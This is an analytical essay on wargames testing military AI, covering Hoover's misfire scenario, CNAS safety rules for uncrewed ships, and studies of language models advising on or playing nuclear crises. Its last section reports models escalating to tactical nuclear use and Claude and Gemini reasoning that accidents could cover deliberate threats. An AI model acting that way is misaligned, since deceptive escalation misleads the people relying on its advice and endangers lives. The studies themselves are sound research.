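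The rest of the scenario was much the same. The United States had announced its missile package for Taiwan, China had responded with exercises, and the United States had sent the USS Abraham Lincoln to exercise with Australian and Japanese forces. Chinese militiamen had fired on an American helicopter without hurting anyone. The Chinese system could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region. It had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat.

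Keating's group argued about it and decided to switch the system on with a human in the loop. A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel, killing several Americans. Politicians in Washington called for revenge, and US ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy. Chinese intelligence reported that President Trump was close to declaring a formal alliance with Taiwan and stationing troops there.

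According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, every group that day chose the human-in-the-loop setting and kept to it however dangerous the crisis became. Keating said on the podcast that he found this reassuring, but that it was disconcerting how strong the temptation was to let a machine do some of the thinking once the sea was full of ships and the rules were unclear.

Unanimity among a few groups is weaker evidence than it sounds. If there were five groups, all five would choose human control about one time in twenty even if 45 per cent of all comparable groups would have chosen full autonomy. The players also came from one city and a narrow set of professions. The finding mainly suggests that people in and around Washington policymaking are reluctant to delegate firing decisions, at least when they have time to discuss them.

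Keating's description also helps explain the puzzling result on accuracy. He writes that the system had reached "only" 95 per cent, and gives this as one reason for caution. In the 2023–24 experiment, 95 per cent was the bottom of the high-accuracy range. If many players shared his reaction, they distrusted the weapon even in the high-accuracy version, and the experiment measured only the effect of distrusting it more.

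The players had chosen to keep a human in the loop, yet the weapon malfunctioned and fired anyway. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, told Keating that meaningful human control requires, at a minimum, that a system never exceed the authority someone has given it. By that standard, the weapon did not provide the human control the players had asked for. A government could make the same mistake if it tested how well a system recognises threats but assumed that its safeguard against unauthorised firing would work.

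Keating noticed that players saw automation itself as an escalation that would alarm the other side. A former head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, similarly told him that if North Korea automated its nuclear launches, he would recommend a much more aggressive American nuclear posture. In RAND's game, players had put their missile defences on full autonomy to show resolve. Keating's evidence suggests that a rival who believes such a signal may become more dangerous in response, which would help explain why the Washington groups did not use it.

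Their preference might be harder to keep in a longer war. Every ship in the Hoover scenario has a crew, so someone on board can always approve a shot. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that defending Taiwan would require fully autonomous weapons that can finish their missions when jamming makes communication impossible. A commander who has lost contact with uncrewed boats cannot keep a human in the loop, and must either let them fight alone or do without them.

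### The objection that the accident is scripted

The chance that a misfire leads to war is the chance of the misfire multiplied by the chance that the two governments then fail to contain it. Engineers can study the first on test ranges, but nobody can test the second with real governments. The organisers write the misfire into the script, since a game that waited for an accident to happen naturally might never get to the governments' response. How players reach their decisions can be relevant to the danger of AI weapons even though the misfire is scripted.

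The accident is also more plausible than the objection suggests. Hoover's script mentions hundreds of incidents in three days. If the system had to assess 300 approaching boats and aircraft, 95 per cent accuracy would mean about 15 wrong assessments, and even 99 per cent would mean three. Some of these errors would be missed threats, and a careful officer or a strict rule of engagement would stop some of the false alarms. But a team that heard "95 to 99 per cent" should still have expected some mistakes.

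The script plays out the same way whatever the players decide, which is harder to defend. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs its wargaming programme, listed consequences among the defining features of a wargame. In her game, the same fishermen die whether a team orders the ships to hold fire at all costs or lets the AI shoot at will. Players may leave thinking that their caution made no difference, when the organisers had fixed the outcome in advance.

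Giving every team the accident let Hoover see how cautious teams respond to one. If only the reckless teams had suffered it, any comparison in the second move would have mixed up the effect of China's posture with the effect of having hawkish players. The setup is also realistic enough, since presidents do overrule their advisers, who then have to manage the results of decisions they opposed. A second version of the game in which the first-move orders changed the odds of an accident would teach players more, but it would need many more teams to yield usable statistics.

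The game also lacks a control group, which adding more teams would not fix. In every version, the weapon that kills the fishermen uses AI, and no team faced the same deaths caused by a frightened gunner who misjudged the boats. The experiment therefore cannot show whether officials respond differently because a machine was involved. They might find it easier to apologise for a software fault than for a sailor's mistake, or they might worry that Beijing would never believe the explanation. Erik Lin-Greenberg's comparison of a lost drone with a lost aircrew had such a control group with only seven teams, and Hoover could add one without changing much else in the script.

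### The objection that Americans played the Chinese leaders

This objection applies mainly to the Washington game. In the 2023–24 experiment, the players took American roles, which many knew from their own careers, and China appeared only in written text. In Washington, the players had to guess what senior Chinese officers would advise. A Chinese general might have fears that the players did not, including how Xi would judge his advice if it went wrong.

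CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* observes that it is hard to get an American general or a member of the National Security Council to give up a day for a think-tank game, and far harder to get Chinese citizens with links to their government. A Chinese official who did come would probably repeat Beijing's public position, since he could hardly reveal how China's leaders would behave in a crisis.

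The People's Liberation Army Daily has repeatedly insisted on human command, even as its enthusiasm for AI has grown, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks. The newspaper argues that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. It is the official organ of the Central Military Commission, which Keating's group was playing, so the American players' choice on the game's central decision at least matched the commission's stated position. But an official newspaper cannot reveal what individual officers think in private, according to the analysis, and a principle about command does not establish what a captain would do with missiles on the way.

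Another defence is that playing the other side teaches Americans about their own assumptions. *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective* (Michaels and Williams, 2025) describes a two-day game at Syracuse University in August 2025 in which 25 international experts, including current and former American officials, planned an invasion of Taiwan as if they worked for Beijing. According to the article, published in War on the Rocks, the exercise led them to question the scenarios that dominate American planning, in which China lands a huge force and strikes American bases first. Keating's group may have gained something similar. An American who has had to explain to an imaginary Xi why a Chinese weapon killed Americans by mistake will perhaps listen differently when a Chinese diplomat calls to explain the same thing.

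This defence works for training but not for prediction. The lack of Chinese players seriously limits the games' predictive value, because the experiment found that American decisions depended on what the team believed about China's intentions. Hoover gave its players clear evidence of those intentions, through either an intelligence report of a secret speech or news that the boats had gone home. In the first days after the deaths, real officials would have to infer them from ambiguous movements and public statements, while their Chinese counterparts tried to work out whether the shooting had been an accident. Americans playing Chinese officials can show how hard it feels to make that judgement, but they already know how Washington thinks.

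## The CNAS test of safety agreements for uncrewed forces, 2023–2024

Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer working with CNAS, looked for rules that Washington and Beijing could adopt in calmer times to make their uncrewed ships and aircraft less likely to collide, fire on each other or cause alarm. In the Hoover games, by contrast, the weapon always fires and the players can only deal with the consequences. In 2023 Shugart asked experts to try out his draft rules in an imaginary crisis, and in March 2024 he set out his proposals in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability*.

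According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the charity's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund granted the project $100,000, and on Founders Pledge's advice a fund run by the German charity Effektiv Spenden gave another $100,000 for the workshop. Founders Pledge had already advised donors in its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* to support confidence-building measures rather than a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons.

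Shugart doesn't expect a ban either, because he considers the large-scale use of lethal autonomous weapons in the air and at sea close to inevitable. In a war each side would jam the other's communications, so both want machines that can keep operating without instructions. Some weapons already in service are hard to tell from the ones a ban would cover, such as Israel's Harpy, a loitering weapon that can select its own targets. And because autonomy is mostly software, an inspector looking at two drones could not tell which one needs a pilot.

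### Four kinds of measure and a Cold War model

Shugart sorts traditional confidence-building measures into four kinds, and navies could adapt all of them to machines:

- **Exchanging information.** One side tells the other where it will test a new armed drone, for example, or what went wrong when one crashed.
- **Exchanging observers or inspectors.** Foreign officers watch an exercise or look over a base.
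- **Rules of the road.** Ships and aircraft keep a safe distance and use agreed signals when they meet.
- **Restraints on forces.** A government keeps certain weapons out of an area, or limits how ready they are to fight.

Most of these are political promises rather than treaties, so a government can usually adopt them without its legislature's approval and can drop them just as easily. Pacific Forum's *Charting a Roadmap for Multiparty Confidence and Security Building Measures* (2023) traces the practice to Europe and the North Atlantic during the Cold War. The model for rules at sea is the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972.

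American and Soviet ships had been shadowing and harassing each other for years, and some had collided. The agreement required captains to follow the international collision regulations. It also forbade them to aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships in mock attacks, or to shine searchlights at the other ship's bridge. Officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents. Neither side had to give up any ships, which helps explain why both could accept it.

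Shugart credits the agreement with fewer and less serious collisions and near misses. It was signed at the same Moscow summit as the first limits on strategic nuclear weapons, so better relations in the early 1970s may account for some of the improvement. The agreement also didn't end the incidents. In February 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American ones off Crimea. The captains knew the rules, but the rules did not settle their governments' disagreement over the Americans' right of passage through those waters.

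Shugart expects the same trouble with China. If ships collide in the Taiwan Strait, or inside the line China draws around most of the South China Sea, Beijing will probably view the incident as having happened in Chinese waters. Washington would see backing down as giving up freedom of navigation. The two countries have had their own safety agreements since 2014, but Chinese warships still passed dangerously close to American destroyers in 2018 and 2023.

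### Rules written for ships with crews

Four texts set out how American and Chinese forces should behave when they meet. The main one is the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014), an agreement between the two countries' defence ministries. In 2015 the ministries added a supplement on air encounters. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which nearly two dozen Asia-Pacific nations accepted in April 2014, offers safety procedures and basic communication plans, according to *Pacific Naval Leaders Agree to Adopt Sea Guidelines* (Marshall, 2014). The other three build on the international collision regulations, which also apply to civilian ships.

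In War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart goes through what each text leaves out:

| Text | Gaps for uncrewed systems |
|---|---|
| 2014 memorandum | Appears to exclude uncrewed warships; has no rule against blinding their sensors or jamming their control links; assumes radio frequencies they may not be able to use |
| 2015 air supplement | Ambiguous on how uncrewed aircraft should avoid collisions; little on how two of them should treat each other |
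| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea | Excludes uncrewed vessels as warships; gives no means of communicating with or between uncrewed systems |
| Collision regulations | Need new terms, lights, shapes, sound signals and distress signals, and rules on the duties of masters and remote operators |

The memorandum excludes uncrewed vessels because of how it defines a military vessel. According to Founders Pledge's notes on the workshop, the memorandum's first section bases the definition on the Code and on Article 29 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 29 requires a warship to have a commissioned officer in command and to be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". An uncrewed patrol boat does not meet this requirement, even if it carries missiles.

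A lawyer could reply that the people steering the boat from shore are its crew, but that argument is harder to make when the boat steers itself. *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* (2024), published by CIMSEC, a forum for naval writers, treats the question as unsettled. A vessel's legal status depends on whether its navy operates it as a warship, as some other government vessel or as an accessory to a conventional warship.

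Under the memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent. That protection may not apply to uncrewed vessels if they fall outside the definition of a military vessel. In December 2016, a Chinese warship in the South China Sea seized an American underwater drone, which had no crew to resist. China returned it five days later.

The gap on jamming may be more dangerous. The memorandum discourages commanders from shining lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel, because a dazzled crew can make mistakes. The nearest equivalent for an uncrewed boat is interference with its cameras, radar or control link. Founders Pledge's notes predict that many remotely piloted systems will have autonomous functions that start when they lose contact. A Chinese captain might therefore jam an American boat's control link as mild harassment and unknowingly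 leave the boat's software in charge of its weapons.

Some duties at sea assume that people are on board. The collision regulations require a lookout, and sailors have a general duty to help people in distress. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, from the US Naval Postgraduate School, identifies both duties as problems for uncrewed vessels. Cameras might serve as a lookout, but a small drone cannot pull anyone out of the water. In early 2024, the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, was working on the issue and planned to issue voluntary guidance for autonomous ships in 2025 and binding rules in 2028.

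Closing these gaps would still leave out some of the vessels most likely to cause trouble, because the memorandum and the Code cover only navies. The American and Chinese presidents committed in 2015 to developing norms for coastguards, but none had appeared by 2021. In the Hoover scenario, militia fishing boats crowded the American carrier group.

### What the other side can check

Because Washington and Beijing trust each other so little, Shugart recommends rules that each can verify the other is following. Sailors on a destroyer can see whether a drone boat is inside a certain area, how fast it is going, whether it shows the right lights and often whether it carries weapons. They can also compare the position it broadcasts with their own radar. They cannot see whether a person or a program is steering it, or how close they can come before it opens fire. Shugart also lists the number of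 drones in an area, who owns them and whether they carry nuclear weapons as hard to verify.

Confidence-building measures may not prevent a flash war, because the rules that are easiest to verify are traffic rules. A flash war depends on when each side's software fires and how it responds to the other side's fire.

According to Founders Pledge's notes, the workshop considered a "shoot second" declaration, in which a government states that its armed autonomous systems will return fire but never fire first. If both sides kept this promise, neither would deliberately start the shooting. But Shugart considers the rules of engagement in the software hard to verify. A government could also break the promise by accident, for example if a drone boat's sensors mistook a flare for a missile and the boat fired in response.

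Traffic rules can still make the mistake less likely. If drone boats keep their distance and signal what they are doing, their opponents' sensors and crews have fewer sudden approaches to misinterpret. But once a machine has fired, the rules don't affect how the other machines respond.

Verification is also a sensitive subject for China. Drawing on work by the arms-control scholar Tong Zhao, Shugart explains that Beijing tends to think inspections favour the stronger side, partly because some Chinese experts believe Washington misused them against the Soviet Union. China wants trust to come before verification, while Western governments usually see verification as a way to build trust. Because China also prefers multilateral arrangements, Shugart suggests working through the regional naval meetings that produced the Code and then adapting the results for bilateral use. The checks he proposes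 mostly involve watching what machines do in international waters, which Beijing may accept more readily than inspectors on its bases.

### Shugart's three options

Shugart arranges his options by how much they require from China. Under the first, which requires nothing from China, the United States would declare that it will apply the 2014 memorandum, the 2015 supplement and the Code to its own uncrewed ships and aircraft. It would preferably do this with other signatories of the Code, and CNAS names Australia, Canada, France, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea. In the declaration, the United States would reserve the right to suspend the new rules at any time.

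The second option is to negotiate small amendments with China. These would make the existing agreements clearly cover uncrewed systems and commit both governments to follow international guidance as far as they can until the new shipping and aviation rules are ready. Either side could suspend these measures too.

The third is a fuller negotiation. Some of its measures provide working radio frequencies for uncrewed craft and rule out interference with their navigation sensors and control links, which fills the gaps already described, while three others are more ambitious.

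One is a way to announce that a platform has "gone rogue", meaning that its owner has lost control of it. This comes closest to dealing with the malfunctions in the wargames. A warning sent before the platform fires would be much easier to believe than an apology afterwards. But a government that wanted to attack and deny it could send the same warning. Sending a warning would also invite the rival to destroy or capture the platform, so a navy might wait and hope to regain control first. And the signal only helps if somebody notices the failure in time, which nobody would if a drone worked normally until it picked the wrong target.

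Another measure would create zones where uncrewed platforms operate only without weapons. Shugart doubts that either government would accept permanent limits in specific areas. He suggests defining types of area in advance, so that one or both militaries could announce the restriction when tensions rise. An unarmed drone can still ram a ship or get in its way, but it cannot start an exchange of fire. Crews on other ships can see whether some types of drone are armed.

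The last measure is a promise not to put nuclear weapons on any uncrewed ship, aircraft or submarine. Under Shugart's fuller agreement, either side could exempt its uncrewed systems from every other measure for as long as it liked, but not from this one. The choice is odd because Shugart wants rules that others can verify, yet he lists the presence of nuclear weapons among the things that are hard to check. An expert he interviewed also pointed out that the promise might conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing which ships and aircraft carry them. But the United States generally keeps nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines already, so the promise would require little change.

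### A crisis in the Spratly Islands in 2030

CNAS held its workshop in Washington in 2023, shortly after the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The participants included current and former senior American policymakers, serving and retired senior officers, diplomatic experts, academics and people from leading AI companies. Some had recently joined unofficial talks with Chinese counterparts and explained what they thought Beijing would accept. Founders Pledge's notes mention no Chinese participants.

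Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the Hoover games, designed the CNAS game with Shugart. It was set in 2030, as China held live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs and islets in the South China Sea that several countries claim. The United States sent a carrier strike group to support the Philippines, and both sides deployed large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and small submarines. Unlike in the Hoover experiment, the scenario didn't depend on a weapon malfunctioning.

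The organisers split the participants into groups and told each group about a different set of confidence-building measures that the two countries had put in place before the crisis. The groups then discussed how the crisis might play out. Comparing groups in this way, as in an experiment, is the right way to find out whether agreements help, but one workshop has too few groups to separate the effect of an agreement from the effect of who was in each group. The CNAS exercise is better understood as a stress test, in which experienced people looked for weak points in a draft. Founders Pledge's attendee thought they found several.

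The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the new rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. Breaking Defense, which had early access to the report, called this conclusion surprising in *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Shugart drew a less encouraging lesson. He writes in War on the Rocks that scenario exercises indicate the measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when uncrewed systems could themselves have a stabilising effect. His lesson is perhaps the more credible of the two, because the organisers and their funders would presumably have preferred to hear that the measures work when they are most needed.

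### The case for following the rules alone

Shugart gave Breaking Defense three reasons for unilateral adoption. First, the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its drones to behave this way anyway. Second, a public declaration by Washington and its partners would set the terms of the debate and put pressure on Beijing. Third, if Chinese machines behave unpredictably, American ones will not add to the confusion. Breaking Defense compares this to driving, where a careful driver and a reckless one have fewer accidents than two reckless drivers would.

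A hypothetical calculation illustrates how much the third reason might matter. Suppose that American machines make a move the other side could not have expected in one encounter out of ten, and that Chinese machines independently do the same. If one such move is enough to cause a dangerous incident, the risk per encounter is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19 per cent. If the Americans eliminated their unexpected moves, the risk would fall to 10 per cent, preventing roughly half of the incidents. If an incident requires unexpected moves from both sides at once, the risk starts at only 1 per cent, and the same change by the Americans would reduce it to zero.

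This only works if the Chinese side behaves the same way afterwards, and it might not. If Chinese captains know that an American drone boat always gives way, they can push it around. Shugart warns in a footnote that an adversary may also provoke a drone on purpose to study how it reacts. A published set of rules would make that easier. He also concedes in War on the Rocks that an American declaration could make China more suspicious, because the United States would be moving first.

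These drawbacks seem tolerable as long as Washington can suspend the rules. But none of the three reasons depends on anything that happened in the exercise. The players' agreement shows that people who knew the subject found the reasons convincing after trying to use the rules in a simulated crisis.

### Losing a machine as a half-rung

Strategists sometimes picture escalation as a ladder, with each rung a more serious step towards all-out war. Shugart calls the use of uncrewed systems in a crisis a stabilising "half-rung". Destroying a drone is more forceful than protesting or blocking a ship's path, but it kills no one. The rival can respond in kind or let the matter drop. Shugart argues that this could relieve the pressure on both governments.

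Shugart compares this to the stability–instability paradox. Johnson's *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (2024) describes the paradox as the idea that nuclear weapons deter all-out war but make smaller conflicts between nuclear powers more likely, and criticises the dominant interpretation of it. In Shugart's version, cheap machines encourage more confrontation, including what he calls "bloodless violence", but make it easier for both sides to stop. *Looking back to look forward*, a Hoover paper on military revolutions, similarly concludes that autonomous systems make it politically easier to use force, which helps states control that force when escalation is a risk.

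Erik Lin-Greenberg's seven teams of players reacted much more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of an aircrew. In *Wargame of Drones*, he offers two reasons for such restraint. Losing a drone is less likely to make leaders angry and less likely to make them want to weaken the rival's forces. Anger should stay low in the South China Sea as long as nobody dies. The second reason is less reliable there, because by 2030 a fleet might depend on its drones to find enemy ships. An admiral who loses most of them in an hour may conclude that the enemy is blinding him before a missile attack.

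Shugart's own account of naval warfare makes this worry more serious. He argues that in the missile age, victory is likely to go to the side that attacks effectively first, and that Chinese doctrine emphasises sudden attack. If both commanders think this way, the half-rung is safest when the machines are few and unimportant, and becomes more dangerous as the two navies come to rely on them. In RAND's game, the losses of uncrewed craft led up to the sinking of a crewed submarine.

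The half-rung also conflicts with the agreements, which is probably why the exercise produced two different lessons. The half-rung works because both governments treat the loss of a machine as minor. Shugart's amendments would bring uncrewed vessels under rules written for warships, so interfering with one would breach an agreement. A Chinese commander who shot down a drone would then have broken a promise between the two governments, whereas today he would only have destroyed equipment. Shugart warns that in a crisis a government might use a violation to justify escalating in return, and that the measures could then increase the danger.

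His exemption clause could avoid this problem. In a crisis, either side could announce that its uncrewed systems no longer follow the rules, which would make the machines expendable again. But the announcement might itself look like preparation for an attack. A government that suspended the rules to allow a harmless exchange of drones could frighten its rival into raising its readiness, a clear case of inadvertent escalation. The two sides could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on what a suspension means, but that requires talks, which China has often refused when relations are bad.

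### The Black Sea and the Himalayas

Events since 2020 give some idea of whether the two lessons hold outside a game. On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then hit it, and the drone crashed into the water. Shugart notes that the pilot's behaviour would have violated the Incidents at Sea agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew, and he wants to close that gap.

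He doesn't think closing the gap would have saved the drone, because the harassment was deliberate and an agreement cannot stop a government that wants to break it. This may be slightly too pessimistic. The pilot meant to interfere with the Reaper, but he may not have meant to hit it, since the collision endangered his own aircraft. If a rule had persuaded Moscow to keep its pilots farther away, it would have prevented the collision. Even if Moscow had broken the rule, Washington could have complained of a specific breach.

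The Black Sea incident fits the half-rung argument better. Nobody died, and the United States did not retaliate with force. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter hit an American EP-3 spy plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China detained the American crew after they made an emergency landing on the island. That dispute was far harder to resolve, because Washington needed its people back and China had a dead pilot to honour. But it also ended without fighting, so the absence of a crew cannot fully explain why the Black Sea incident stayed small. Both incidents were single collisions, whereas the Spratly scenario had two uncrewed fleets in the same waters for days.

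India and China had signed agreements limiting military build-ups and the use of weapons along their disputed Himalayan border. These did not prevent a series of deadly clashes that began in 2020, but the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms, and Shugart thinks the agreements may have kept deaths down. By early 2024, both sides were regularly violating the agreements, and some Indians considered them almost meaningless.

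This case partly contradicts the lesson that such measures do little in a crisis. The agreements failed to prevent the fighting but seem to have made it less deadly, because soldiers on both sides had become used to keeping guns out of their confrontations. In effect, the agreements had added their own half-rung to the escalation ladder. That kind of restraint takes years of practice, and a rule announced in the middle of a crisis might not have the same effect.

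The closest measure on Shugart's list is the zone where drones operate unarmed. If American and Chinese drones had patrolled the Spratlys without weapons for several years, their commanders might keep to the habit even while the drones were ramming one another. But Shugart expects the two governments to reject permanent zones and instead announce temporary ones when tensions rise, which is also when he expects them to set the other measures aside.

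## Games that gave AI to the decision-makers, 2023–2026

AI may also influence a crisis when officials use it to read intelligence and draft options for a president. It could misread a rival, or recommend force more readily than people would. In 2023, researchers began to test these concerns. In some games, officials faced a rival that relied on AI, and in others a language model (a program such as ChatGPT that produces text) replaced the officials.

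### A rival whose AI is a mystery

CSIS ran its two games in early 2023 to test the claim that AI destabilises crises. CSIS considered that the claim had until then rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames. RAND's single game would count as an illustrative wargame.

The players advised Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally Orange had a maritime dispute with nuclear-armed Purple. CSIS invented the countries so that players would bring fewer opinions about China to the game. In the first round, Green faced only a tense standoff. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at two bases in Orange and killed four Green advisers. In the third, Purple struck Green's own ports, early-warning radars and satellites.

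Every player knew that Purple used AI, but only one group had the intelligence estimate of how extensively Purple used it. In the first round, the two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or in how forceful the responses were. More than 60 per cent of the players in each group combined several kinds, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. The groups also rated the nuclear risk similarly in both later rounds.

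The only significant difference appeared in the third round. Players who did not know what Purple's AI could do chose a harsher conventional response, arguing that a heavy blow would end the fighting sooner. Players who had an estimate of its capabilities preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out.

CSIS takes the overall result as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory. The design cannot really support this conclusion because no group faced a rival without AI, and CSIS itself suggests adding a version in which one does. The games tested the effects of ignorance about a rival's AI, and ignorance about its missiles might have had the same effects.

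The third-round difference is also weak evidence that the estimate influenced players. CSIS reports about six comparisons between the groups. If the estimate had no influence and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold is 1 − 0.95⁶, or roughly one in four. The players in each room also discussed the crisis together, so the 29 players' choices were not independent.

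The discussions may be more useful than the statistics. For example, some players worried that an attack on Purple's communications would leave its AI advising Purple's leaders from outdated information. An attacker who wanted only to slow Purple down could therefore worsen the advice its leaders received, which would be a new route to inadvertent escalation.

### Two councils against one China team

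GPT-4 made the decisions in a December 2023 game at George Mason University in Virginia, whereas in the CSIS games AI appeared only in the players' briefing. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the George Mason game, which adapted Hoover's Taiwan scenario. The game kept the crippled American destroyer but had no misfiring weapon.

Nine people, many of them former officials, formed a council of deputy cabinet members. GPT-4 filled the same nine posts and drew up joint recommendations. Members of the university's National Security Institute played China and responded to each council separately over three turns. Unlike in the CSIS and Hoover games, the opponent could react, so the two crises could end differently.

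| Issue | Human council | GPT-4 council |
|---|---|---|
| Stranded destroyer | Reach it, using lethal force if necessary | Use force only if China directly threatens American forces |
| Blocked trade routes | Escort merchant ships through the strait | Hold high-level talks |
| Cyberattacks and jamming | Secretly attack the Chinese jamming systems | Strengthen defences |
| Sanctions | Hit whole industries and Xi Jinping, and threaten a major bank | Target the military commanders involved |
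| Diplomacy | Draw red lines and state the consequences | Stress de-escalation and state no consequences |
| International law | Justify the threat of military and economic action | Look for a legal remedy after a Chinese anti-satellite test |

China backed down against the human council. It moved its forces away from Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of Taiwanese islands close to the Chinese coast, and reopened contact between the defence ministries. Against GPT-4, China seized the islands and kept up its blockade to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan.

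On the last turn, GPT-4 recommended preparing a rapid military response around the islands, while the humans decided not to fight for them. The China team said afterwards that GPT-4's change came too late to alter its opinion that the human council was willing to go to war and the GPT-4 council was not.

GPT-4 would seem the safer adviser if judged only by its number of aggressive recommendations, but the crisis it advised on ended with an invasion. This does not show that threats work better than restraint. The human council's orders could have led to a much larger war if the China team had interpreted the escorts and the cyberattack as the start of an American offensive.

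The contest was also unequal because the China team was present for some of the human council's conversations, so it could judge the humans' resolve from more than their orders. If the team knew which council was a machine, that may also have affected its judgement. Jaffer and Jones warn that the Americans who played China may have assumed that Beijing would think as they did.

GPT-4 was an unreliable participant. On the first turn it ranked the goals of only four of its nine officials and left out the preliminary recommendations the organisers had asked for. But it proposed evacuation plans and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, which the human council had not considered. The human players said they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if an aide or an AI assistant had suggested them.

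### A less cautious GPT-4

GPT-4 looked less restrained in the language-model half of the Hoover experiment, although the scenario was closely related. *Human vs. Machine* had each model write out a discussion among six imaginary players and then choose from the same options as the human teams. It used three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the newest, which came out in 2024.

GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, matched the human teams on 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often people and the model chose the action. But the count gives the same weight to firing at Chinese ships as to raising defence production, and GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two to open fire. All three models are now obsolete, and the results don't show whether newer models would match people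 more or less closely.

All three models were more likely than the human teams to order ships to hold fire unless fired on, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the new AI weapon choose targets. When the researchers asked for a discussion between the players before the decision, GPT-4's choices became more aggressive and more similar to those of the human teams.

In their discussions, the imaginary players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the choices. This is a serious problem for using a language model to stand in for Chinese generals, because it would have to reproduce how they differ from American ones.

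The contrast with George Mason probably comes partly from the instructions. George Mason had GPT-4 act as a set of officials and write its own recommendations, while Hoover told it to imitate a team of human players and choose from a list. Hoover also compared the models with 48 human teams, whereas George Mason compared GPT-4 with a single council, which happened to be so forceful that almost any adviser would have looked cautious beside it.

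### What later studies found

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tests models without an opponent. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 400 short scenarios, 100 of them about escalation, and swapped different countries into them to produce 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void, and the model must advise it either to accept the existing border or to send troops into the disputed area.

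All seven models in the benchmark date from 2024. Alibaba's Qwen2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models from Meta recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, a commentary published before the two presidents met in May 2026, reports that almost 45 per cent of Qwen2's choices were escalatory. It also describes a follow-up study of seven American and Chinese models, in which DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10 per cent of crisis scenarios.

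The commentary presents this mainly as a problem with Chinese models. The nuclear results give that view some support, but the benchmark does not, because CSIS describes Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro as about as escalatory as Qwen2. It is also unclear whether 45 per cent is too high. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their questions have no objectively correct answers and propose giving the same scenarios to human experts for comparison. Until somebody does, the benchmark can rank models against each other but cannot show whether any is more aggressive than a human adviser.

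The models showed a national bias that can be measured without a human comparison. When only the country names changed, they often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. An American official could therefore get more forceful advice than a Chinese official who asked the same model about the same dispute.

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play whole crises against each other at King's College London, rather than answer single benchmark questions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all released in 2025, played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On each turn, both models simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

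Over 21 games, Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of the games it played, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini deliberately chose it, in one game. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing, and the mildest action any of them took was to return to its starting position.

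Payne's game also included accidents. With a small probability, the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one and disclosed the change only to that model. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games and caused two of the three all-out wars, both times after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less escalatory nuclear action.

Some models then tried to take advantage of their accidents. Claude reasoned that an accident could cover for deliberate nuclear threats, and Gemini planned to exploit its new reputation for recklessness. A human government might be tempted to do the same. In the Hoover scenario, that possibility would give Beijing another reason to doubt an American claim that the weapon had misfired.

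For anyone testing an AI adviser, the most useful result is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its appearances in games without a deadline, but in all of its appearances in games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot completely separate their effects. Still, a government that tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline could have concluded that it was safe.

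*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) objects to the premise of such studies. It repeats the point that leaders will not hand nuclear decisions to AI, and adds that they would not blindly follow its advice either. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It argues that the real danger comes from arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that leave people less time to decide.

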